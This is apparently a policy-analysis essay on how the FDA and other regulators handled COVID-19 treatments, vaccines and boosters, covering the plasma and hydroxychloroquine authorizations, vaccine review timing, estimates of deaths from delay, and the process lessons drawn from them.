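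Dexamethasone is an old, inexpensive steroid, and its effect depended on how ill the patient was. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those who received it died, compared with 41.4% of those who did not, so it prevented about one death for every eight patients treated. Among those on oxygen, the death rates were 23.3% with the drug and 26.2% without it. Patients who needed no breathing support did slightly worse with it, though chance could explain that. The investigators announced the result on June 16, the day after the FDA revoked the hydroxychloroquine EUA.

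The plasma comparison included about an eighth as many patients as the Mayo programme had enrolled by mid-August. With nearly 5,800 people in each group, chance could account for a gap of only about 1.6 percentage points, so a benefit close to the one Hahn described would have been obvious.

Britain had advantages in running such a trial, including a single health service with linked records, which the United States lacks. RECOVERY did not stop recruiting patients for plasma until January 2021, almost five months after the American authorization. Because it enrolled only hospital patients, it could not test whether plasma helps people in the first days of illness.

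### Pressure or a low bar?

Most of the evidence of political pressure comes from the House panel, whose Democratic majority had an interest in blaming Trump. But the panel published the emails and text messages it relied on, along with an interview with Hahn.

The documents on hydroxychloroquine show more clearly that the White House contacted the FDA than that it influenced the agency's decision. On the morning of March 28, the television host Mehmet Oz emailed Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, to praise the French results. She forwarded the message to Hahn within the hour and wrote, "We should talk." The FDA issued the EUA the same day, but BARDA's request was presumably already well advanced.

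The pressure over plasma was more direct, because the president had set a date and attacked the agency for missing it. But Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and blood products, had told Hahn on August 21 that he expected an analysis of new plasma samples by August 23, the day the FDA issued the EUA. The reviewers may have kept to their own timetable, though they probably knew about the president's.

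The competing explanation is that the law allowed both decisions. An EUA requires only a reasonable belief that a product may be effective. RAPS reported that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, thought plasma probably helped only slightly but that the data met this standard. Hahn said career scientists had made the decision. Marks later described the bar for COVID-19 treatments as "somewhat variable", according to Pink Sheet's *Analyzing the Evidence For The Convalescent Plasma EUA*.

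Hydroxychloroquine's history after June helps separate the two explanations. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wanted the EUA reinstated. Navarro's medical adviser, Steven Hatfill, drafted a new request and arranged for the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit to submit it on July 6 without mentioning the White House's role. Hahn told the House panel that Navarro had pressured him inappropriately. The FDA refused the request around August 10.

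Less than two weeks later, the FDA authorized plasma. The White House had pushed hard for both treatments, but RECOVERY had produced a clear answer on hydroxychloroquine, and no trial had yet done so for plasma. This suggests that pressure works best when the evidence is too thin to settle the question and the standard lets officials decide either way. That autumn the FDA also resisted pressure over vaccines, for which it had set a stricter standard in advance. A handful of decisions cannot prove this, and the FDA might have authorized both treatments under a president who had never mentioned them.

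The applicants may have mattered too. BARDA was part of the office of Robert Kadlec, HHS's assistant secretary for preparedness and response, who made the plasma request himself. Both requests therefore came from the FDA's own parent department, and such requests are harder to refuse than a company's.

No law required Hahn to make the 35% claim, so the low legal bar does not excuse it. Emily Miller, whom the FDA had hired as its chief spokesperson at the White House's insistence, told him to "message positive always". But Hahn had already written to his staff that he liked the figure, so the mistake was at least partly his own.

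### Was it reasonable to act early?

Hahn's general defence was that the FDA should move fast in a pandemic and change course as data arrive. Pink Sheet's *Hydroxychloroquine EUA Is First Rx Victim Of Hahn’s ‘Move Fast, Course Correct’* treats the June revocation as an example. The argument is strongest for March 2020, when thousands of people were seriously ill, no treatment had been shown to work, and doctors were already prescribing the drugs. An EUA limited to hospitals could steer some of that use to places where staff could monitor patients' hearts. The FDA revoked the EUA after 79 days.

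By August the FDA could no longer say that doctors had no other treatments. In its plasma memo, the agency acknowledged that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator, and that remdesivir, an antiviral drug with an EUA since May, shortened recovery. The reviewer still found no "adequate, approved, and available alternative", which was legally correct because the FDA had approved neither drug for COVID-19.

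Critics reply that early access makes it harder to find out whether a treatment works. According to *Innovation Law and COVID-19*, American patients overwhelmingly chose the Mayo programme, where they were sure to receive plasma, over trials where they might receive a placebo, and randomized trials struggled to enrol enough people. The programme began drawing patients away from trials in April, months before the EUA. About 15 randomized plasma trials were still under way in the United States when the EUA gave doctors wide freedom to use plasma outside trials, according to The Hospitalist's *Convalescent plasma actions spark trial recruitment*. Marks conceded that the programme had grown larger than the FDA expected and that the agency should have pushed harder for randomized trials earlier.

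There is less evidence that the hydroxychloroquine EUA slowed trials. The EUA excluded patients who could join a trial, and by mid-June an American trial called ORCHID had enrolled more than 400 of its planned 510 patients.

The FDA might have been able to offer plasma early and still learn whether it worked. Where plasma was scarce, hospitals had to leave some patients untreated anyway, and researchers in Iran, Iraq and China used such patients as a rough control group. If the programme had distributed scarce units by lottery and followed the patients who missed out, just as many people would have received plasma and the FDA would have had a fair comparison. Doctors would have had to accept the lottery, and hospitals to report on untreated patients as well. But the programme had published outcomes for 20,000 patients before the August decision, and RECOVERY needed fewer than 12,000 to find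 out whether plasma worked for people in hospital.

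## The vaccine authorizations

The FDA authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine on December 11, 2020, 336 days after the virus's genome became public. According to *Innovation Law and COVID-19*, the previous record was about four years, for mumps. The FDA's formal review took 21 of the 336 days. Unlike the plasma reviewers, the vaccine reviewers had data from a randomized trial with tens of thousands of participants. Roughly 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 during the review, and critics still argue that the agency should have moved faster.

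### Paying for doses before the results

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department that aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, the first of them by January 2021. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

Vaccine developers normally run trials in sequence. Phase 1 trials test safety in fewer than 100 volunteers, phase 2 trials look for an effect and for common side effects in up to several hundred, and phase 3 trials test in thousands whether the vaccine prevents disease. Companies pause between phases partly to avoid paying for a more expensive trial that the results may show isn't worth running.

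The six companies in Operation Warp Speed overlapped these steps. One told GAO that it reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks before starting phase 3, instead of the usual six months. By January 2021 five companies had started phase 3, all before finishing phase 1. At least three began testing in people before completing some of the animal studies, relying on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. But every company collected safety and antibody results from a small group before injecting thousands of people.

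Companies also started large-scale manufacturing while the trials were running, which they would rarely do with their own money. Suppose a company thinks its vaccine has a one-in-three chance of working, and it loses the cost of early production if the vaccine fails. The company expects two failures for each success, so starting early is worthwhile only if the earlier sales are worth more than twice that cost. If the government covers the cost, the company has no reason to wait.

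The government's calculation differs greatly from a company's. Więcek, Johnston and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Vaccines at Velocity* that having vaccines 30 days earlier would have averted about 53,000 American deaths by July 2021. They work for 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for faster vaccine trials. If the whole $13 billion had bought only that month, each death averted would have cost about $245,000, while American agencies commonly value preventing a death at around $10 million.

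Companies had different degrees of financial protection. Moderna received up to $955 million in federal money for trials and manufacturing, as well as an order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no U.S. government money for development. Its $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses guaranteed a buyer only if the vaccine worked, so Pfizer would have borne the cost of failure. Its German partner, BioNTech, had a €375 million grant from the German government. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce also ordered doses in advance.

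Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates of three types, two of which had never been used in a licensed vaccine. If each candidate had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 91%. If candidates of the same type succeeded or failed together, it was about 70%. The United States eventually authorized four of the six.

Some of the speed was luck. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease, so the autumn wave of infections brought the results forward. The money could not remove every bottleneck, and some manufacturers waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to supply by the end of March.

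### The two-month rule

The FDA could have held vaccines to the same low legal standard as plasma, but it asked for much more because hundreds of millions of healthy people would take them. In June 2020 it told companies that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. On October 6 it published guidance asking for phase 3 data with a median follow-up of two months after the last dose, which means that at least half of the participants had been followed for that long. GBH (2020) reported that the agency also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group.

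Most side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks, so two months of follow-up would catch them with a little time to spare. An ordinary licence application usually includes at least six months of safety data. The FDA asked for data on severe cases because a few experimental vaccines for other diseases had made the illness worse in people who later caught it. Reviewers could only rule this out by comparing severe cases in the vaccine and placebo groups.

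The two-month rule made it very unlikely that the FDA could authorize a vaccine before the presidential election on November 3. On October 5 the New York Times reported that White House officials, including chief of staff Mark Meadows, were blocking the guidance, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. The next morning the FDA published five pages of its advice to vaccine makers in briefing papers for its advisory committee, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). The White House cleared the guidance that day. President Trump called the new rules a "political hit job". Two administration officials told reporters that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had gone through the usual review.

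CEI's *It seems clear Dems pressured the FDA to delay the COVID vaccine* makes the opposite accusation, that the FDA held the vaccine back because Democrats feared it would help Trump. The date of the guidance is consistent with either accusation. The medical reasons for the guidance would have applied without an election, but they do not show that two months was better than six weeks.

The rule affected when Pfizer applied. Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022) quotes the journalist Brendan Borrell's report in The Atlantic that the company had planned to consider applying after 32 participants had caught COVID-19. Pfizer instead announced its first results on November 9, with 94 cases, and waited another 11 days for the safety data.

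Thirty-two cases would probably have been enough to show that the vaccine worked. If a vaccine prevents 95% of cases, only one or two of the 32 should be in the vaccinated group, and six or fewer would have met Pfizer's criterion for success. But there would have been much less evidence on severe disease. The trial had recorded nine severe cases in the placebo group by mid-November, and an analysis at 32 cases, about a fifth of the final total, would probably have included fewer than five. So Pfizer might have had to wait for more cases even without the two-month rule.

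### Three regulators and one set of data

| Vaccine | US application | US authorization | British authorization | EU authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | Nov 20, 2020 | Dec 11, 2020 | Dec 2, 2020 | Dec 21, 2020 |
| Moderna | Nov 30, 2020 | Dec 18, 2020 | Jan 8, 2021 | Jan 6, 2021 |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | None | None | Dec 30, 2020 | Jan 29, 2021 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Feb 4, 2021 | Feb 27, 2021 | May 28, 2021 | Mar 11, 2021 |

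The FDA reviewed each application in 18 to 23 days. Its staff reran the companies' analyses from the records of individual participants, which few other regulators do, and checked the manufacturing data. They published their findings and presented them to the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that met in public. The committee supported Pfizer's vaccine 17 to 4 on December 10, and some of the dissenters objected only to including 16- and 17-year-olds. It supported Moderna's 20 to 0 a week later and Johnson & Johnson's 22 to 0 in February. The committee's votes do not bind the FDA, but the agency authorized each vaccine the day after the vote.

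Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), used rolling review, in which a company submits each part of its application as soon as it is ready instead of submitting everything after its last trial ends. Laboratory and manufacturing data come first, and reviewers settle their questions about them while the trial continues, so when the final results arrive, there is little else left to check. The British government formally asked the MHRA to assess Pfizer's vaccine on November 20, the day Pfizer applied to the FDA, and the MHRA authorized it 12 days later.

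Rolling review does not fully explain Britain's lead, because the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had also been reviewing Pfizer's data this way since October. The EMA was working towards a conditional marketing authorization, a licence that covers all EU countries and puts continuing duties on the company, whereas the MHRA granted a temporary permission for emergency supply. EU law still applied in Britain at the time and let any member state grant such a permission, although some British ministers credited Brexit. The EMA had planned to decide by December 29 but brought the meeting forward to December 21 under pressure from European governments, so its original timetable had at least some slack.

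The FDA had also been in close contact with the companies for months before they applied. Its nine-day lag behind Britain probably came mostly from rerunning the analyses and preparing for the public meeting. People who think the FDA was too slow therefore have to argue that one or both of these steps were not worth the delay.

### What the trials could not detect

| Vaccine | Participants | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, control group | Efficacy |
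|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | about 43,500 | 8 | 162 | 95% |
| Moderna | about 30,400 | 11 | 185 | 94% |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | about 11,600 | 30 | 101 | 70% |
| Johnson & Johnson | about 43,800 | 116 | 348 | 67% |

Efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevented. With groups of equal size, Pfizer's figure is 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The last column is a poor way to rank the four vaccines because their trials differed. Johnson & Johnson counted only moderate and severe illness, gave one dose instead of two, and ran part of its trial where newer variants were spreading. *Potential Therapeutic Targets and Vaccine Development for SARS-CoV-2/COVID-19 Pandemic Management* reports that its efficacy in the United States was 72%, and 86% against severe disease. AstraZeneca pooled two trials, and some participants in one of them had mistakenly received half of the intended first dose.

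Even trials of this size miss rare side effects. About 21,700 people received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial, so even if none of them had a particular reaction, its true rate could be as high as one in 7,000. Another four months of follow-up would not have changed that, because finding a rarer reaction takes more people.

Regulators therefore relied on monitoring after authorization. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report possible side effects to a national database, and researchers compare the number of reports with the number they would expect without a vaccine. By January 2021 the CDC had found 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. At that rate, Pfizer's trial would probably not have produced a single case. More than 70% of the reported cases began within 15 minutes, so clinics could catch most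 of them by asking people to wait after the injection. That spring, monitoring linked both vaccines to rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, and the FDA added a warning in June.

### What the wait cost

The economist Garett Jones claimed that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives. Więcek and colleagues made a more careful estimate by fitting a model of the epidemic to recorded deaths, then rerunning it with the vaccination campaign starting earlier. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty about how well the vaccines worked and how long protection lasted.

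| Vaccines available earlier by | US doses given by Jan 1, 2021 | US deaths averted by July 2021 | UK deaths averted by July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days (what happened) | 4.5 million | – | – |
| 30 days | 24 million | 53,000 (45,000–74,000) | 10,000 (6,000–14,000) |
| 60 days | 56 million | 116,000 (100,000–153,000) | 31,000 (22,000–43,000) |
| 90 days | 56 million | 133,000 (117,000–173,000) | 48,000 (40,000–67,000) |

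By this estimate, a vaccine would have had to arrive nearly two months earlier to reach Jones's figure. Even the 30 days in the table is longer than the FDA's 21-day review. If deaths averted are proportional to the time saved, eliminating the review would have averted about 37,000 American deaths, and matching Britain's pace would have averted about 16,000.

These figures are probably too high for a change in approval dates alone. In the model, the first country to approve a vaccine can use all the doses that Pfizer and Moderna had made so far, but other countries had ordered many of them. The third month adds little in the United States because the supply would have run out. The benefits also become harder to estimate over longer periods, since people vaccinated earlier lose their protection earlier. When Więcek and colleagues extended the 60-day scenario to January 2022, the American range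 ran from 32,000 extra deaths to 222,000 fewer. On the other hand, companies might have made more doses in 2020 if they had expected an earlier decision.

Nursing home deaths provide a check that depends much less on vaccine supply. According to Borrell's article, part of which Hot Air (2022) reposted, about 5,000 of the country's 1.4 million elderly nursing home residents were dying of COVID-19 each week in early December. Moving the whole campaign a week earlier would have prevented roughly 5,000 deaths multiplied by the share of deaths that vaccination prevents. If that share was between 50% and 80%, each week of delay led to 2,500 to 4,000 deaths in nursing homes alone. Więcek and colleagues cite another estimate that vaccinating residents three months earlier would have saved 40,000 of them, or about 3,100 a week.

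Britain authorized a vaccine nine days before the United States did. If states could have started giving doses nine days earlier, matching Britain would have saved about 3,000 to 5,000 lives in American nursing homes, and perhaps three times as many across the country. But states were slow to use the doses they had. *Innovation Law and COVID-19* calls the early rollout "tragically slow" and blames a lack of federal money and coordination.

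Officials could have protected nursing home residents without authorizing the vaccines for everyone. Birx, the White House coordinator, asked Hahn and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, to encourage Pfizer and Moderna to apply for compassionate use, which would have let doctors vaccinate residents while the trials finished. No such programme went ahead. One objection is that it could have drawn patients away from trials, as the plasma programme had, but this was much less of a concern by November, when the Pfizer and Moderna trials had enrolled nearly everyone they needed. A stronger objection is that the trials had included few people as frail as nursing home residents.

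More time could have been saved earlier in the year. Więcek and colleagues estimate that companies could have completed two months of follow-up by late August if they had started large safety trials in the spring. To show by then that the vaccines worked, researchers might have needed to deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, and regulators had no settled rules for accepting evidence from such trials.

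Regulators could also have stretched the supply. From the end of December, Britain extended the gap between doses from three weeks to as long as 12 so that more people could have a first dose. Więcek and colleagues cite a modelling estimate that this averted about 10,000 deaths by September 2021. The FDA kept to the trial schedule, saying it could not judge how long one dose protected people because 98% of participants in Pfizer's trial had received both on time.

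### Did the public review build trust?

Defenders of the delay say a hurried decision would have put people off the vaccine. FDAnews' *FDA Releases Tougher Vaccine EUA Guidance Despite White House Holdup* quotes the FDA as saying that being clear about its criteria was "critical to building public confidence". The FDA had reason to worry, because in Pew Research Center surveys the share of Americans who said they would definitely or probably get a vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September. It recovered to 60% in late November.

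The recovery came after Pfizer and Moderna announced about 95% efficacy but before the advisory committee's first vaccine vote, and the announcements alone could explain it. Więcek and colleagues instead judged that hesitancy was low and fairly stable that autumn. Nobody has measured how many people accepted the vaccine because of the public review.

The Commonwealth Fund estimates that vaccination prevented about 1.1 million American deaths through November 2021. If the extra nine days led to 16,000 deaths, the review would have needed to increase the number of people vaccinated by about 1.5% to save as many lives, assuming that those people benefited as much as everyone else. For the full 21 days, the increase would have to be about 3.4%. These increases are small compared with the swings in Pew's surveys, which makes the FDA's argument plausible.

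Borrell answers that confidence mattered little at first, because supply took about four months to catch up with demand. A few million doubters in December would not have left any doses unused. From about April 2021, though, the country had more doses than willing recipients, and any lasting distrust would have caused deaths. The dispute therefore depends on whether distrust from a rushed start would have lasted until spring. Więcek and colleagues found that if 10% fewer people had accepted the vaccine, a 30-day head start would still have averted about 40,000 American deaths by July, but the benefit would have been much smaller if the reluctance had continued past the summer.

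### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the CDC recommended that doctors stop giving the Johnson & Johnson vaccine while they investigated a rare side effect. Six women under 50 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low counts of platelets, which help blood clot. About 7.2 million people had received the vaccine, according to Advisory Board's *The J&J vaccine 'pause' is over* (2021). The agencies also wanted to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, can make this condition worse.

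The pause lasted 11 days. By April 23 investigators had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million recipients, which raised the estimated rate from about 0.8 per million to 1.9. The agencies decided that the benefits still outweighed the risks and let vaccination resume with a warning. In May 2022, with safer vaccines widely available, the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's to people who could not or would not take another.

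The national vaccination rate fell in late April for the first time since February, and some commentators blamed the pause. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* found no evidence that the pause had changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. It suggests that most people who were eager for the vaccine had already received their injections by then.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, used online surveys of about 89,000 American adults to track hesitancy among the unvaccinated from March 30 to May 13. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. This share would rise even if nobody changed their mind, because willing people get vaccinated and leave the group. But among Latino, Asian and Native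 American respondents, hesitancy had been falling and began to rise during the pause, so the pause may have discouraged some people in those groups.

People did lose confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine itself. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, surveyed 557 unvaccinated adults during the pause. Nearly half said it had reduced their confidence in that vaccine's safety, but about three-quarters said it had not changed their willingness to take Pfizer's or Moderna's. The CDC's web page mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots without saying that there were six, and more than half of the respondents guessed that there had been at least 100. This was a small convenience sample, but it suggests that the CDC could have reassured some people by giving the number.

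European countries provided a rough natural experiment a month earlier, when 19 of them briefly stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine because of similar clots and nine did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared how uptake changed in the two groups, adjusting for supply. First doses of any vaccine ended up about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused. Chance could easily explain that difference, because with only 28 countries, the paper's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way. News of the pauses also crossed borders, so people in the comparison countries may have reacted to them.

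In Absolutely Maybe's *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, the health researcher Hilda Bastian reviewed 12 studies of the American and European pauses and found little sign that doubts had spread to other vaccines. She thinks the pause did more harm in South Africa, which followed the American decision. South Africa had only Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to give its health workers, so vaccination stopped for two weeks as a new wave of infections was beginning. The United States could keep vaccinating during its pause because it had two other vaccines.

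### The booster dispute

By the summer of 2021, protection from the first two doses was fading. Israel began giving third doses to people over 60 at the end of July. On August 18, senior American health officials, including the heads of the FDA and the CDC, announced that boosters would be available starting the week of September 20 to all adults who had received their second dose at least eight months earlier. They said the plan depended on review by the FDA and the CDC's advisers, but they had named the date before either had examined the evidence. In 2020, by contrast, the FDA had published its criteria for authorizing vaccines before it had seen any results.

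The two leaders of the FDA's vaccine office, Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, announced within two weeks that they would leave the agency. In September they and other scientists argued in The Lancet that the evidence did not yet support boosters for the general population and that unvaccinated people would gain more from the same doses.

On September 17 the FDA's advisory committee voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over. It then unanimously supported them for people over 65 and those at high risk of severe disease. The FDA authorized Pfizer's booster on September 22 for those groups and for people whose work exposed them to the virus. The CDC's advisers voted 9 to 6 against including the workers, and CDC Director Rochelle Walensky overruled them. In November the FDA authorized boosters for all adults without convening its committee.

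The strongest evidence against the sceptics is an estimate of how many deaths the delay caused. CIDRAP's *US delays, mixed messages in COVID booster rollout* describes a study of Americans aged 55 and over. About 56,600 vaccinated, booster-eligible people in this group died of COVID-19, and the researchers calculated that 29,418 of them would have lived if the United States had matched Israel's booster campaign.

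The committee's vote probably explains little of that figure. Its members supported boosters for people over 65, the group at greatest risk, and people in that group who had received Pfizer's vaccine could get one within days of the date officials had promised. The United States was already well behind Israel when officials announced their plan in August. Uptake was also low once boosters were available, with only about a quarter of Americans boosted by January 2022, compared with half of people in Britain. Changing eligibility rules and public disagreement among officials may have reduced uptake, but the estimate cannot separate their effect from that of the late start.

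## What separated the successes from the failures

The FDA authorized convalescent plasma on August 23, 2020 and its first COVID-19 vaccine 110 days later. The same FDA centre reviewed both products, under the same law, commissioner and president. For plasma, the agency had a comparison among treated patients, with no untreated group, while for the vaccine it had a large randomized trial and criteria it had published two months earlier. The agency's general competence can't have changed much in 110 days, so the difference probably lies in how it handled each product.

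### Eight cases side by side

The table adds six cases to these two. Several entries are judgement calls, especially those on staffing. For the two treatments, the second column shows who asked for the authorization.

| Case | Suppliers | Rules prepared in advance | Published standards | Advisers meeting in public | Surge capacity | Direct information from users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
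| CDC test kit | 1 | Emergency law, no backup plan | None for finished kits | No | No | No | Faulty kits, 25 days without a second test |
| South Korean test kits | More than 20 invited | Yes, since 2016 | Yes | Standing expert body | Officials closed applications | Yes | Working tests in 10 days |
| American diagnostic tests after February 29, 2020 | Hundreds | No | Yes, but they kept changing | No | Staff tripled, still too few | Some | Many more tests, many flaws, long backlog |
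| Antibody tests | 164 by the end of April 2020 | No | None until May | No | No | No | Many poor tests on sale |
| Hydroxychloroquine | One government office | Emergency law only | Legal minimum | No | Not the constraint | Very little | Revoked after 79 days |
| Convalescent plasma | One government office | Emergency law only | Legal minimum | No | Not the constraint | Yes, but no comparison group | No benefit for most hospital patients |
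| First vaccines | 6 candidates | Yes, before the results | Yes | Yes | Enough for a few applications | Yes | Effective vaccines after reviews of 18 to 23 days |
| Vaccine boosters | 3 authorized vaccines | No, officials set the date first | No | Yes | Not the constraint | Yes | Late start, low uptake |

### Which features went with success

The factor most closely associated with success was direct information from users. South Korean officials checked every testing laboratory's work within weeks, and American monitors noticed blood clots linked to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after only six cases. In the failures, officials were mostly guessing. The FDA didn't know how many laboratories were running the CDC's kit, how many antibody tests companies had sold, or what had happened to most of the patients who took hydroxychloroquine from the stockpile.

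Even the vaccine campaign had a large gap here. Lee Fleisher was chief medical officer of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services during the campaign. He said on a 2024 panel that his agency never learned who had received the first doses, because nobody billed the government for them, and so could not find the vulnerable people the campaign had missed (Alliance for Health Policy, *Lessons Learned From Crisis*, 2024).

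Both clear successes also had published standards before any product arrived. The American diagnostic tests show that publishing standards is not enough, because the FDA kept revising its templates while developers waited in the queue.

Preparation helped only where it matched the problem. The United States had a tested emergency law in 2020, and the FDA used it to authorize the CDC's kit in a day, but there was no plan for a kit that didn't work. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics* describes a group that the FDA, the CDC and the Medicare agency had set up after earlier outbreaks to help laboratories put authorized tests into use. That group could do little in February, when there was only one authorized test.

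Having several suppliers guards against delay but not against bad products. Antibody tests had far more suppliers than the vaccines did, and their quality was much worse.

The link between public advisers and good outcomes is weak. South Korea did well with experts who worked alongside officials, and the booster decisions went badly despite open committee meetings. A public committee may still protect an agency from pressure, since the public can see when officials depart from its advice. That visibility did not stop the CDC's director from overruling her advisers on boosters for workers.

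The surge capacity column is the oddest, because neither success depended on a large review staff. South Korea stopped taking applications after a month, and the FDA's vaccine reviewers had three applications in the first winter. By contrast, the FDA tripled the staff reviewing tests and still fell behind. The number of applications per reviewer seems to be what matters, and a regulator can lower it by limiting applications as well as by hiring.

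The table does not show whether somebody other than the maker checked that a product worked before most people used it. This happened in South Korea, where the government compared each kit with its own test, and with the vaccines, where the FDA reran the companies' analyses of controlled trials. The makers of antibody tests checked their own products. The FDA reviewed the CDC's data, but those data came from earlier reagents than the ones in the kits.

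Eight cases cannot show which of these features caused the successes, partly because South Korea and the first vaccines had most of them at once. Anyone filling in such a table also already knows how each case ended, which could bias the entries. The comparisons between plasma and vaccines, and between the two policies the FDA issued on March 16, 2020, are the closest and therefore more informative than the table as a whole. Of the two FDA policies, the one that never required an application attracted most of the weak products.

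### General competence explains less than process

The main inference is that the design of each process predicts its result better than the agency's overall quality does. South Korea's record also supports this. The KCDC struggled to test for MERS in 2015 but tested very well for COVID-19 in 2020. The same government was then slow to vaccinate, partly because its emergency law did not cover vaccines.

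A serious objection to comparing plasma with vaccines is that the FDA asked more of vaccines because hundreds of millions of healthy people would take them, so the better process was partly a response to higher stakes. Perhaps agencies design good processes when a mistake would be enormous and visible, and cut corners otherwise. Process would then be as much a result of the stakes as a cause of success. General competence still would not explain the difference, because the FDA knew how to set a standard in advance and did not do so for plasma.

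### The rival explanations

*Incapacitated* (Lindsey 2022), a study for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, gives the best-developed alternative. Lindsey argues that the United States lacked state capacity, meaning suitable structures, organization, skills and focus. In his account, the CDC had become a research body that worked at the pace of academic publishing, and the FDA, since the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s, had cared more about keeping bad drugs out than letting good ones in. He says both agencies kept following their usual procedures when the emergency came.

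His best evidence comes from outside 2020. During the Zika outbreak of 2015–16, the CDC fell behind on tests, switched to one that worked less well, and failed to supply a test to commercial laboratories. Mpox testing had similar problems in 2022. The CDC sent all tests through its network of public laboratories and insisted on confirming the results itself, and doctors needed a state health department's permission for each test. Laboratories had completed only about 2,000 tests by the end of June, six weeks after the first American case. Over a million finished vaccine doses sat abroad because the FDA had not yet inspected the plant that filled them.

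Three failures of the same kind in seven years are hard to blame on bad luck. But in all three, the CDC made testing depend on one narrow channel, as the process explanation would predict. South Korea rebuilt its process after a comparable failure with MERS, while the CDC did not rebuild its own. So general capacity may matter most after a failure, when a government either replaces a bad design or keeps it.

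Lindsey treats Operation Warp Speed as the exception and credits a switch from "peacetime" to "wartime" methods: backing several vaccine candidates, guaranteeing purchases and overlapping trials. These are all features of the process, and the remaining disagreement is whether a weak agency can adopt them whenever it wants to. The Biden administration closed the programme and did not launch Project NextGen, a successor for newer vaccines, until April 2023, which suggests that good designs do not spread quickly by themselves.

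National death tolls, which Lindsey also uses, are a weak measure of how well regulators performed. By his figures, the United States had 310 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by the end of August 2022 and Britain had 305, even though Britain ran the RECOVERY trial and authorized a vaccine before the United States did.

Leadership is a weaker rival explanation. President Trump was in office for the antibody tests, plasma and the first vaccines, so his presidency cannot explain why they turned out differently. Lindsey doubts that another president would have prevented the CDC's failure, and the booster dispute happened under President Biden. Individual officials still mattered. The FDA published its advice to vaccine makers while the White House was reportedly still blocking the formal guidance, and a more timid commissioner might have waited.

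Money explains more of the difference. A small research group at the CDC designed the first test kit, whereas Operation Warp Speed committed billions of dollars, enough to fund several vaccines at once. No change of procedure could have replaced that money. Testing never had an equivalent programme, and in early 2021 GAO was still urging HHS to publish a comprehensive national testing strategy, a recommendation HHS only partially accepted. But many of the missing features needed little money. Setting a deadline for antibody test makers to apply would have taken some FDA reviewers' time, and joining the CDC's calls with laboratories cost almost nothing.

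Time is the strongest rival explanation. The FDA first told companies what it wanted from a vaccine about five months before Pfizer applied, and nobody could have run a process that long for a test in February 2020. Time probably explains much of the gap between the CDC's kit and the vaccines. It explains little of the gap between plasma and the vaccines, since the FDA had had more than seven months when it authorized plasma. Officials had had well over a year and a half by the time of the booster dispute. South Korea had no more time than the United States in January 2020, but it had prepared in 2016. Governments need months to write rules, but they can do that work before an emergency instead of during it.

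### Did the lessons last?

In 2022 the HHS Office of Inspector General made six recommendations to the FDA about emergency tests, and the FDA agreed to all of them. By the end of March 2026 the inspector general had closed four as implemented:

- revising the guidance on emergency applications
- giving inexperienced developers better help
- setting up formal channels with laboratories
- working with other agencies on a national testing strategy

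The other two closed as unimplemented on September 29, 2025. One was an online system for submitting and tracking applications. The other was a set of ready-made test templates for new pathogens, the closest American counterpart to South Korea's prepared rules. FDA officials had called such templates a key lesson of the pandemic. Unless the agency has done this work another way, its reviewers will again be writing templates while applications arrive.

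The CDC's formal record is better. The HHS Office of Inspector General made six recommendations in its audit of the failed kit and closed all of them as implemented, four in May 2024 and two in January 2025. They covered written procedures for making kits, clearer oversight, document control, quality management, and a documented way to find enough staff and laboratory space in an emergency. Closing a recommendation means that the auditors accepted the CDC's evidence that it had acted, but it doesn't show how well the new procedures would work in an emergency.

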